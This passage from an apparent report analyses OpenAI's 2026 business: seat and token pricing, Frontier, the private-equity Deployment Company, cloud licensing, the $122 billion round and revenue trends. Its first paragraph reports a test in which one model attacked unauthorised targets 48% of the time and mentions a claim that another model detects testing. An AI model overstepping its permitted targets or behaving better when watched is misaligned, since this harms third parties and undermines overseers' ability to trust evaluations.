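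OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model attacks anything other than the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra often detects when it is being tested. If so, it may have behaved better in the test than it would in real work.

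## How does OpenAI sell to businesses?

Small companies usually buy ChatGPT at a fixed price per employee. Large ones sign contracts and pay for what their staff and agents use. Companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software pay by the token through the API. In 2026 OpenAI set up a business with private equity firms to place engineers inside client companies, and it gained the right to sell all its products on any cloud. By November business customers brought in about half of OpenAI's revenue, up from just over 40% in March.

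### Seats, credits and tokens

A small company can sign up for ChatGPT Business with a credit card, without speaking to a salesperson. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* lists two kinds of seat. A Standard seat costs $25 a month, or $20 a month with a yearly commitment, and covers Chat, Work and Codex up to a usage limit. A Premium seat has a higher limit and costs $125 a month, or $100 a month with a yearly commitment. Employees who reach their limit have to wait unless the company has bought credits, which everyone on the plan shares.

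OpenAI has capped new Business subscriptions at 200 seats since 24 August, so larger companies have to negotiate an Enterprise contract. According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, Enterprise customers on credits buy a pool in advance, and employees have no individual caps unless an administrator sets them. The default limit on overspending is "No limit", so work can continue after the pool runs out, and OpenAI may bill for the extra. This lets employees finish what they are doing, but an agent that runs all night could spend a lot before anyone looks.

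Other Enterprise customers pay in dollars for each token, even when they use Instant, the quick chat mode that customers on credits can use without limit. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 200 credits or $8 per million input tokens, so a credit is worth about four cents. OpenAI estimates that a typical Codex task with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol uses 2 to 15 credits, or 8 to 60 cents at that rate.

OpenAI prices its API separately, charging $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. That is more than three times what GPT-5.4 cost in March, though a better model may need fewer tokens or fewer attempts to finish a job. Customers can also pay for speed in Work and Codex, where "Fast" mode doubles the price and "Ultrafast" normally multiplies it by six.

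OpenAI has changed how small companies pay for Codex. On 2 April it introduced Codex-only seats with no fixed fee and no usage limit, so that a team could try the agent on a few tasks and pay only for those. According to a notice later added to OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026), new Business customers could no longer get these seats from 24 June. They now choose between Standard and Premium seats and buy credits if they run out of included usage.

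### What a heavy user costs

Suppose one employee asks ChatGPT ten short questions every working day. Her colleague, a programmer, gives Codex jobs that use 20 million tokens a day, about three times as many as the racing game took. Of the 20 million, 19 million are input that OpenAI has recently processed and charges for at a discount, 800,000 are new input, and 200,000 are output. The last column of the table shows the cost of 20 working days at OpenAI's dollar prices.

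| Employee | Standard seat | Premium seat | Payment by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short questions a day | $25 | $125 | about $1.30 |
| Heavy Codex use with GPT-6.2 Sol | $25, plus credits beyond the limit | $125, plus credits beyond the limit | $110 |
| The same use with GPT-6.2 Astra | $25, plus credits beyond the limit | $125, plus credits beyond the limit | $440 |

Without a usage limit, the programmer's usage would be worth four to eighteen times the price of a Standard seat, based on OpenAI's prices rather than its costs. The example is not extreme, since OpenAI says Codex costs about $100 to $200 per developer per month on average, with wide variation.

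When a company pays by use, it takes on the risk that OpenAI carries under a fixed price. The programmer's bill quadruples if he picks the stronger model, and he may not see it. Sarah Friar told shareholders in August that customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff run up AI bills freely, to watching "cost per unit of intelligence", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. She pointed to OpenAI's recent price cuts as its response.

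### Frontier and the consultancies

OpenAI sells a platform called Frontier that helps companies manage AI agents when they have too many to monitor individually. Companies can use it to track which files each agent can open, what it has done, and how well it performs.

A company might use Frontier to run an agent that compares suppliers' invoices with the company's orders. Frontier would connect the agent to the order database and could run it alongside agents working on other invoices. It would record each action and test the results so that staff could see which invoices the agent got wrong. The agent would also have its own identity, much like an employee's login, which could let it read invoices but not pay them.

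OpenAI's page for Frontier shows the platform managing agents from other companies as well as OpenAI's own. This could be valuable to OpenAI because a customer who came to prefer Claude for some tasks might still run Claude agents on Frontier. The page doesn't list a price.

Installing something like this takes a lot of work, and OpenAI doesn't have enough people to do it for every customer. So it has signed up consultancies, which have large staffs and already know their clients' systems. AI Native Landscape's *OpenAI's Enterprise Pivot* lists McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini as members of OpenAI's "Frontier Alliances" program. In July OpenAI also put $150 million into a partner network that included BCG, Bain and Accenture, according to Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

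McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company have invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI set up with private equity firms. Companies often ask consultants like these which AI to buy, so the investment is a potential conflict of interest.

### Engineers inside client companies

OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" work inside a client's organization, building AI systems with its staff. The data company Palantir made this way of selling software famous. OpenAI uses it because many large companies have bought access to a model and then not known how to use it. Arnaud Fournier, who led such a team at OpenAI for four years and became chief technology officer of the Deployment Company, told the Journal that the gap between what models can do and how people use them had never been so large.

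In its launch announcement for the Deployment Company, OpenAI (2026) describes a typical job. The engineers first look for where AI could be most useful. They then pick a few processes with the client's managers, and build and test a system for each that connects to the client's data and tools. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's internal program, said a team usually has one to five engineers and a job can last from a few months to several years.

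The Spanish bank BBVA has given the most detailed example. Its staff had spent months on a credit risk analysis tool when an OpenAI engineer showed them a different way to build it, including a group of agents that checked the other agents' work. The tool's accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%.

This improvement is believable given how much agents gain from catching their own mistakes. But BBVA is also an investor in the Deployment Company, and Zhao's summary leaves out how the bank measured accuracy. A credit tool that is wrong one time in five can help an analyst prepare a case, but the bank would be unwise to let it approve loans.

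OpenAI has bought companies to get more engineers. Tomoro, a consulting firm whose clients include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic, was to add about 150. In July OpenAI agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios reported in *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) that the deal would bring the total to hundreds. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex* that OpenAI announced a third purchase in June, subject to approval. It wanted that company, Ona, for its product, which would give Codex a suitable place to run long tasks.

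### The venture with private equity firms

On 16 March, the day the Journal reported Fidji Simo's remarks about side quests, Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) described advanced talks between OpenAI and TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital. The venture would be valued at about $10 billion before the investors put in about $4 billion. Advent joined them later.

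A private equity firm buys companies, tries to make them more profitable, and sells them after some years. It usually controls their boards, so it can press their managers to try a new tool and, if the tool cuts costs at one company, introduce it at the next. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) points out that many of these companies are too small to have their own AI experts. OpenAI says the venture's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. It would take a large sales force years to sell to that many mid-sized companies one by one.

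#### The final terms

OpenAI launched the venture on 11 May as the OpenAI Deployment Company, with 19 investors and more than $4 billion. TPG led the investors, who included Goldman Sachs, SoftBank and Warburg Pincus. OpenAI owns a majority and controls the company. It supplies the models, lends some of its engineers, and shares early knowledge of what its next models will be able to do. It also invested $500 million and has an option to add $1 billion.

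The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had guaranteed the private equity investors a return of 17.5% a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the guarantee. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* adds that the guarantee lasts five years and that OpenAI must make up any shortfall.

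A guaranteed 17.5% return on $4 billion is $700 million a year. If the venture earned nothing, OpenAI would owe about $3.5 billion over the five years, or nearly $5 billion if the return compounds. The investors would be taking little risk unless OpenAI got into financial trouble, so their money looks more like an expensive loan than a bet on a new company. The guarantee also makes the $10 billion valuation hard to take seriously, because investors have less reason to argue about the price of their shares when OpenAI has promised them a profit.

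OpenAI was raising far more money elsewhere when it agreed to this. According to The Next Web, it wanted the firms' companies as customers and didn't need their cash. That makes sense if the companies become large, lasting users of its models. But no one has reported that the firms promised to buy only from OpenAI, and Goldman Sachs also invested in a similar $1.5 billion venture with Anthropic.

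#### How it has done

In July the Deployment Company was still choosing its first clients. It planned to favor companies that had long worked with OpenAI, which are not necessarily the ones the venture's investors own. Brad Lightcap, whose special projects included the venture, announced in August that he was leaving OpenAI.

In November The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that private equity firms and AI companies were still working out how to charge clients of their joint ventures and hire enough engineers. Even 500 engineers, in teams of three, could work at only about 170 of the 2,000 companies at a time. To reach the rest, the Deployment Company would have to build systems that it can install repeatedly with few changes. Otherwise its income will grow only as fast as its staff, as a consulting firm's does.

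### Which clouds can sell OpenAI's models

Large companies often prefer to buy AI from the cloud provider that already holds their data. Their security staff have already approved that provider, and the cost goes on a bill they already pay. For years, Microsoft's Azure was the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's models. Some customers of Amazon's cloud, AWS, moved to Azure to get them, according to TechRepublic's *AWS to Resell OpenAI Products After Microsoft Loses Exclusive License*. Others presumably stayed with AWS and used Claude, which Amazon sold.

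*OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal* (2026) describes how the restriction loosened in stages. In October 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI run products on other clouds as long as customers didn't reach them through the API. In February 2026 Amazon announced an investment in OpenAI and said one condition was an exclusive deal to host Frontier. Microsoft denied the same day that the deal would be exclusive, and in March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action. The October wording left room for a dispute because an agent platform is a product, but its agents repeatedly call a model, much as an API customer does.

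The two companies settled the matter on 27 April with a new agreement. OpenAI summarizes the main terms:

- OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud.
- New products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.
- Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.

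Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so in the agreement Microsoft was permitting something already partly under way. Amazon's customers can now buy OpenAI's leading models. The price tracker CloudPrice lists GPT-6 Astra on Amazon's AI service at $10 and $50 per million tokens, the same as OpenAI charges directly, and a second version at 10% more.

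The last of the four terms was costly for OpenAI. If Albergotti's source was right that Microsoft kept as much as $8 billion a year from these sales, OpenAI's 20% share was worth up to $2 billion a year, about a twelfth of its revenue at the time. OpenAI apparently now earns nothing directly when a company buys its models from Microsoft, which gives its salespeople a good reason to steer customers to Amazon or to OpenAI itself.

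### From 40% of revenue to half

OpenAI has not published an exact definition of enterprise revenue. It discusses Codex and the API alongside the figure, so the total very probably includes revenue from both, as well as from staff plans and large contracts. Fees from the Deployment Company should count too, because companies normally include the sales of a business they control. Advertising presumably counts as consumer revenue, although businesses pay for it.

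| Date | Enterprise share | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 40% | Friar, looking back in August |
| 31 March | more than 40% | OpenAI |
| August | more than half | Friar, according to a person at a shareholder meeting |
| 4 November | more than half | Greg Brockman |
| 10 November | half | Friar, in an interview |

In March OpenAI expected the two sides to be equal by the end of 2026, so it reached its goal several months early. The two November figures differ slightly, possibly because Friar was rounding. Brockman's comes from Lü's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026) and Friar's from Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

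Friar also said that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter while total revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's other figures. Total revenue in the second quarter must have been about $6.8 billion. If businesses paid half of the $10 billion, they paid $2.5 billion the quarter before. That is only 37% of second-quarter revenue, but OpenAI had already reported a business share of more than 40% in March.

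The share may really have dipped in the spring, since Microsoft's payments ended in late April, or "doubled" and "half" may both be approximate. If the share was still 42% in the second quarter, doubling would have taken it to about 57% in the third, which is closer to what Brockman said than to what Friar said. The direction is clear either way. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also linked the quarter's growth to enterprise products and newer models, citing a person familiar with the matter.

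The share also depends on how OpenAI counts sales through Microsoft. In March OpenAI had $24 billion of annualized revenue, at least $9.6 billion of it from businesses. Counting everything Azure customers spent would have added as much as $8 billion, all from businesses, and raised the enterprise share to about 55%. So by Anthropic's method, OpenAI may already have been earning more from businesses than from consumers when it announced the goal.

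Denise Dresser, who was in charge of OpenAI's sales, left in August after eight months, the day before Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue. Dali Rajic replaced her.

### What customers have reported

OpenAI names many customers in its sales material but publishes few results that anyone could check. In her April letter, Dresser listed Goldman Sachs and State Farm among the new customers and DoorDash and Thermo Fisher among those buying more, without saying what any of them had gained. On its page for Frontier, OpenAI promises "billion-dollar impact" and describes an unnamed manufacturer that used AI to plan more than $1 billion of investment. That figure measures planned spending rather than savings.

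BBVA's figures are better supported because the bank's own head of risk transformation described the project. But the customers that speak most publicly tend to have other ties to OpenAI. For example, Dresser named Goldman Sachs as a customer a month before it invested in the Deployment Company.

Independent evidence is mostly indirect. Ramp's payment records show that the share of its customers paying OpenAI barely changed between April and June, so businesses were not leaving in large numbers. But these records don't show whether the software was worth the money. Epoch AI's staff found that the best models still fell short of what they would expect from a colleague, but they tested the models on their own research, not a system that engineers had spent months adapting to one company.

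Axios lists spending, intellectual property and security as concerns that might hold businesses back. OpenAI's engineers could ease the concern about spending by finding uses that pay for themselves, but they may worsen the one about intellectual property. OpenAI says in its announcement that the Deployment Company will work out which solutions are most effective and bring those lessons to more organizations. A bank that has spent a year improving its credit analysis with an OpenAI engineer might not want other banks to benefit from that work.

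A company may also hesitate to buy because it worries about depending on one supplier. In April Axios described the private equity deals as a way for AI companies to get businesses "hooked" while they are small and earn more from them as they grow. Ramp noted that it is easy to switch from one company's API to another's. Switching will be much harder for a company whose purchasing, credit checks and customer service all run on agents that OpenAI's engineers built around OpenAI's models.

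## What was in the $122 billion funding round?

Investors promised OpenAI $122 billion in the funding round that closed on 31 March 2026, with 90% of it coming from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon could hold back $35 billion until OpenAI went public or reached an undisclosed milestone, and SoftBank paid in three installments. Both had paid in full by October. Amazon and Nvidia also supply much of OpenAI's computing power, so part of what they invest comes back to them as sales.

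### Who promised the money

OpenAI announced most of the round a month early. *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which OpenAI published on 27 February, listed $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and said the company expected more investors to join. Later investors added about $12 billion. OpenAI let individuals invest for the first time, through their banks, and they contributed more than $3 billion of this. The rest came mainly from investment firms, including TPG, which later led the investors in the Deployment Company.

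OpenAI called the total "committed capital", meaning investors had promised the money but might pay some of it later or only under certain conditions.

| Investor | Promised | When it was due | What the investor has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15 billion | 31 March 2026 | All of it, by the end of March |
| Amazon | $35 billion | On a milestone or a US stock listing | All of it, by the end of July |
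| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each in April, July and October | All of it, by 1 October |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Not in OpenAI's announcements | Unclear |
| Others | about $12 billion | Presumably at closing | Presumably all of it |

At most $87 billion was therefore free of Amazon's condition when the round closed. SoftBank was due to pay $20 billion of that in July and October, so OpenAI can't have received more than $67 billion by the beginning of April.

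It probably had less, because Nvidia doesn't seem to have paid everything at once. Nvidia (2026) reported adding a net $31 billion to its stakes in private companies in the six months to 26 July, but only about $18 billion of that in the first three months. Even if all $18 billion went to OpenAI, Nvidia would still have owed about $12 billion in late April. It may have paid the rest since, but these totals can't confirm that because they include its other private investments.

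Accounts of Microsoft's role in the round differ because they describe different dates. RTÉ's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in record funding round* said in February that Microsoft "did not participate", though the technology site GeekWire noted that it still had an option to join. On 31 March, OpenAI listed Microsoft's "continued participation", and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not disclosed how much it invested.

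Microsoft's contribution to the round was probably small. Microsoft had committed a total of $13 billion to OpenAI by the end of December, according to Game Industry Library (2026), and Microsoft's accounts gave the same total for 31 March. Any new money was apparently too little to change a figure rounded to the nearest billion.

SoftBank borrowed the money for its share of the round. It arranged a $40 billion bridge loan mainly for this investment (*Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). A bridge loan is a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with other financing. SoftBank drew $10 billion for each of the first two payments and sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds for the last. These bonds pay more interest because the borrower is riskier. Newtalk新聞's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026) describes the sale as the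 largest of its kind by any company. SoftBank has since repaid the bridge loans, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), but it still owes the bondholders, regardless of how OpenAI performs.

Separately from the round, OpenAI expanded its revolving credit line to about $4.7 billion. Much like a credit card, a revolving credit line lets a company borrow up to the limit, repay, and borrow again. OpenAI had not used any of its credit line when the round closed.

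### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes the two parts of its $50 billion investment. The first part, $15 billion, had only ordinary closing conditions. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) therefore overstates the conditions when it says that all $50 billion depended on OpenAI hitting targets.

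Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy them if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. If neither happened by the end of 2028, the obligation would lapse.

These terms favored Amazon. The agreement set the price per share in advance, so Amazon could still buy at the February price if OpenAI became more valuable. If OpenAI missed the milestones and never went public, Amazon could keep its $35 billion.

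Amazon blacked out the milestones in the public version of the agreement. The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (2026) cited three people involved who said that reaching AGI was one possible trigger for payment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) also described a technological milestone. GeekWire thought the milestone was unlikely to be AGI, because Altman had told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But he was talking about deals that end at AGI, and this milestone would make Amazon pay, so he may not have ruled it out.

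Amazon completed its investment without a stock listing. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* cites a July filing showing that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon gave no reason. Reaching the milestone would have required it to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, so the $13.7 billion looks like a voluntary purchase unless that period spanned the end of June. The final payment could have been voluntary or required.

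### What an $852 billion valuation assumes

The $852 billion is a post-money valuation, which includes the new investment. Subtracting the $122 billion leaves $730 billion, the agreed value of the company before the round. The new investors together get about 14% of OpenAI (122 divided by 852). The valuation counts all the promised money, so without Amazon's conditional $35 billion it would have been $817 billion.

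OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is the price of the new shares multiplied by the total number of shares. The new shares are preferred shares, whose owners usually have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company fails or is sold cheaply. Ordinary shares lack that protection, so they should be worth somewhat less.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 35 times its annualized revenue of $24 billion. The valuation was 65 times its actual 2025 revenue, which The Next Web gives as $13.1 billion.

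A high multiple only makes sense if revenue grows a lot. For investors to earn 15% a year for five years, OpenAI would have to be worth about $1.7 trillion by 2031. The revenue it would need depends on the stock market's revenue multiple for the company by then, and multiples are usually lower for older, slower-growing companies.

| Multiple of revenue in 2031 | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
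|---|---|---|
| 20 | $86 billion | 29% |
| 10 | $171 billion | 48% |
| 5 | $343 billion | 70% |

OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025 by Friar's figures, so even 70% growth would be a slowdown. But few companies keep growing that fast for five years, and growth gets harder as a company gets larger. The table also leaves out any future share sales. Each sale would leave existing investors with a smaller part of the company, so OpenAI would have to grow faster than the table shows to give them the same return.

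OpenAI's valuation had already been rising before this round. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025. From October 2024 to March 2026, the valuation rose more than fivefold, while annualized revenue rose four- to sixfold, depending on which of OpenAI's two figures for 2024 is right. Investors were therefore paying roughly the same multiple of revenue as in October 2024, though OpenAI was now spending far more.

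### When suppliers fund their customer

Critics of the AI boom worry that chipmakers and cloud companies are giving AI companies the money to buy the suppliers' own products. Car makers do something similar when they lend buyers the price of a car. The practice is legal and common, but it can make sales look healthier than they are if the customer couldn't have paid otherwise.

Here is how one dollar from Nvidia might travel. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's chips through cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave. The 60 cents in the third step is an assumption.

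1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $1 and gets $1 of OpenAI shares.
2. OpenAI pays the dollar to a cloud company for computing.
3. The cloud company spends 60 cents on Nvidia chips and the rest on buildings, power, staff and its own profit.
4. Nvidia reports 60 cents of sales. In the quarter to July 2026 it kept 75% of its revenue after production costs, according to Nvidia (2026), so making the chips costs it about 15 cents.

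Nvidia has spent $1.15 and received 60 cents. It has 55 cents less cash, but it can report more sales and profit, and it owns shares that cost a dollar. No ChatGPT user has paid anything yet. Nvidia gains from both the shares and further sales if OpenAI does well, but loses both its investment and a large customer if OpenAI fails.

Amazon's arrangement is more direct because Amazon sells computing to OpenAI itself. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was expanding an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, AWS, by $100 billion over eight years. It also agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon then listed this commitment among the highlights of its first-quarter results. OpenAI has therefore promised Amazon $138 billion, nearly three times the $50 billion Amazon invested, and would have to find at least $88 billion of it elsewhere.

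In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying in stages as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia systems into use, Fortune (2025) reported. The Wall Street Journal later described that plan as "on ice", according to *OpenAI snags $110 billion in investments from Amazon, Nvidia, and Softbank*. The February announcement doesn't tie Nvidia's $30 billion to particular purchases in this way, though in the same announcement OpenAI said it would use another five gigawatts of Nvidia computing capacity.

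Since then, Nvidia has taken on a different kind of risk. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would back the construction of a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The campus will run almost entirely on Nvidia chips. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia may have to cover lease obligations of up to $105 billion, more than three times what Nvidia pledged in the funding round. Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's chief financial officer as saying that the guarantees take effect in phases from fiscal 2029 and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent.

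Investors noticed the risk. After the first reports of these guarantees in July, the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt against default roughly doubled, from about $40,000 to $82,000, according to a fund manager quoted by The Next Web. That is still a low price for such insurance.

#### Is the demand real?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answers that AI is now doing useful work and that its output is "productive and profitable". Nvidia's sales partly support him. Its data center business took in $89 billion in the quarter to July. Its entire $30 billion pledge to OpenAI is about a third of that, so money circulating between the two companies can't explain most of the demand. Estrada (2026) called the results the "toughest rebuttal yet" to people who think AI is a bubble.

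But Nvidia's sales show how much AI companies and cloud providers are willing to spend, and some of them are also spending investors' money. The venture investor Tunguz notes that the amount customers owed Nvidia grew by 64% that quarter, while revenue grew by 18%. Nvidia attributed the increase in the amount owed to longer payment terms for certain customers with good credit. Tunguz expects Nvidia to finance more of its customers.

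OpenAI's revenue is better evidence of demand from users, because the big investors' money isn't needed to explain it. ChatGPT had more than 50 million subscribers in March, and businesses were paying over $800 million a month. It is harder to tell whether users will ever pay enough to cover computing costs. In the spring of 2026, they were paying far less than that.

### The round compared with the bills

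In February, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion training and running its models through 2030, according to a report by The Information that RTÉ summarizes. Evans reported a similar figure that month, $600 billion. If the $665 billion covers the five years from 2026, it averages $133 billion a year, more than five times OpenAI's annualized revenue in March.

At that average, the $122 billion would last about 11 months and the credit line less than two weeks. In practice the money would last longer, since OpenAI has income and its spending was due to start lower and rise as new data centers opened. The round covers only 18% of the forecast cost, so OpenAI would have to pay for the rest with revenue, loans and more investment. By October it was already looking for at least $30 billion more, according to a Bloomberg report that 凤凰网's *软银完成对OpenAI最后一笔投资，300亿美元承诺全部到位* (2026) repeats.

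According to RTÉ, The Information also reported in February that OpenAI expected to burn more than twice as much cash through 2030 as it had previously forecast. Cash burn is what a company spends beyond what it takes in, so it will be smaller than the $665 billion if OpenAI's revenue grows. OpenAI has not confirmed these leaked forecasts.

OpenAI had already promised a large part of the money to its suppliers. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. With the $138 billion promised to Amazon, that makes $388 billion, more than three times the size of the round. OpenAI also has contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, among others.

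These promises help explain why OpenAI wanted more customers whose payments grow with their use.

### Did the investors require the change of strategy?

OpenAI announced the $110 billion on 27 February, Simo attacked "side quests" in the second week of March, Altman closed Sora on 24 March, and the round closed a week later. The timing is consistent with investor pressure, and The Next Web connects the retreat from Sora with the need to justify such a high valuation. But it offers no evidence that an investor asked for the closure, and it wrongly lists the collapse of the Disney deal, which resulted from the closure, among the causes.

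Investors probably did not force the decision. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had made their pledges before Simo spoke, and SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only customary closing conditions. The investors who joined in March had little power to make demands, because OpenAI had more offers than it needed. Friar told CNBC late that month that the round had passed $120 billion, well above the original target of $100 billion, and that "people really believed in this AI revolution" wherever she went (*OpenAI raises additional money to bring record funding round to $120 billion*). As finance chief, she had an incentive to describe investors as keen, but the final total of $122 billion supports her account.

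OpenAI was also presenting itself as a company that serves businesses before the cuts. Its February announcement listed Codex first, then paying business users, then ChatGPT, and didn't mention Sora. OpenAI may have chosen that order because investors liked it, or because its leaders had already decided what mattered most.

Amazon's agreement is the best evidence that investors had some influence. Alongside the investment, OpenAI agreed to build a system with Amazon that lets agents remember earlier work and act across a company's software. It also made Amazon the only other cloud company allowed to sell Frontier. According to GeekWire, Amazon's obligation to invest the $35 billion would have ended if the collaboration agreement had ended early. OpenAI therefore had a large financial incentive to put people and chips into agents for businesses.

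The published terms contain no demand to close Sora, though Amazon's undisclosed milestones could include one. The most likely explanation for the shift is that OpenAI and its investors wanted much the same thing. OpenAI had too few chips, and the investors wanted a company that could eventually cover its costs and go public.

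## What had the strategy achieved by December 2026?

OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled from $24 billion in March 2026 to about $50 billion in September, then barely grew for the next two months. By November, half of its revenue came from businesses, as it had planned, and tens of millions of people were using Codex and ChatGPT Work. But OpenAI had not caught up with Anthropic, its losses were still growing, and it had postponed its IPO until 2027.

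### Revenue from March to November

OpenAI published the March figure itself. Most of the later ones come from investors, leaked documents and unnamed sources.

Revenue grew slowly in the spring. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter. Growth was slow partly because Microsoft, under a new agreement, stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue in late April. If those payments were worth $2 billion a year, the upper estimate, OpenAI's revenue would have grown about 24% had they continued.

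OpenAI's revenue rose much faster over the summer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported in mid-August that annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, and third-quarter revenue was nearly 50% higher than the second quarter's. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, attributes the increase to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

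| Date or period | Revenue | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $24 billion annualized | OpenAI |
| April to June | $6.7 billion in the quarter | The Wall Street Journal |
| Mid-August | more than $40 billion annualized | PYMNTS |
| September, first figure | nearly $70 billion annualized | Axios |
| September, corrected figure | about $50 billion annualized | The Financial Times |
| July to September | $10 billion in the quarter | The Information, Bloomberg |
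| End of November | about $50 billion annualized | The Wall Street Journal |

Most of the third-quarter growth probably came in August and September. Revenue was about $3.4 billion in August (a little over $40 billion annualized) and about $4.2 billion in September ($50 billion annualized). That leaves only $2.4 billion of the quarter's revenue for July, barely more than in an average spring month. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the timing is consistent with new products driving the growth.

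These monthly figures are approximate. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI combines recent subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. An annualized figure that includes a projection can exceed the money actually coming in.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

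Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion and that its enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue in September was almost $50 billion.

Both figures described the same month, so revenue hadn't fallen. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the higher figure came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud companies in full. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) presents the correction as a sign that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had claimed. The correction is poor evidence of that, because customers had spent the same amount either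 way.

In April, Semafor's source had estimated that counting partners' sales in full would add up to $8 billion. If that estimate and the $20 billion difference are both right, these sales more than doubled in under six months. But the partners keep much of that money.

### Two flat months

OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, the Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December. According to a Korean summary of the article, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), one of the Journal's sources said this was about 20% below the company's internal forecast for the quarter. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) gives the shortfall as "nearly 20%", which implies a target of about $62 billion.

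That target fits an earlier report. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI expected annualized revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year. Steady growth to that level from $50 billion at the end of September would have brought annualized revenue to about $63 billion by the end of November. To reach $70 billion on time, OpenAI would now have to add $20 billion in one month.

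The shortfall looks much smaller against the forecast OpenAI gave investors. According to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, OpenAI forecast revenue of nearly $13 billion for the fourth quarter and $35 billion for the year, about 16% above its earlier forecast for 2026. Revenue that stayed flat at an annual rate of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI could almost meet the fourth-quarter forecast without growing. It may have made that forecast after seeing that sales had stalled.

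#### Was GPT-6.2 to blame?

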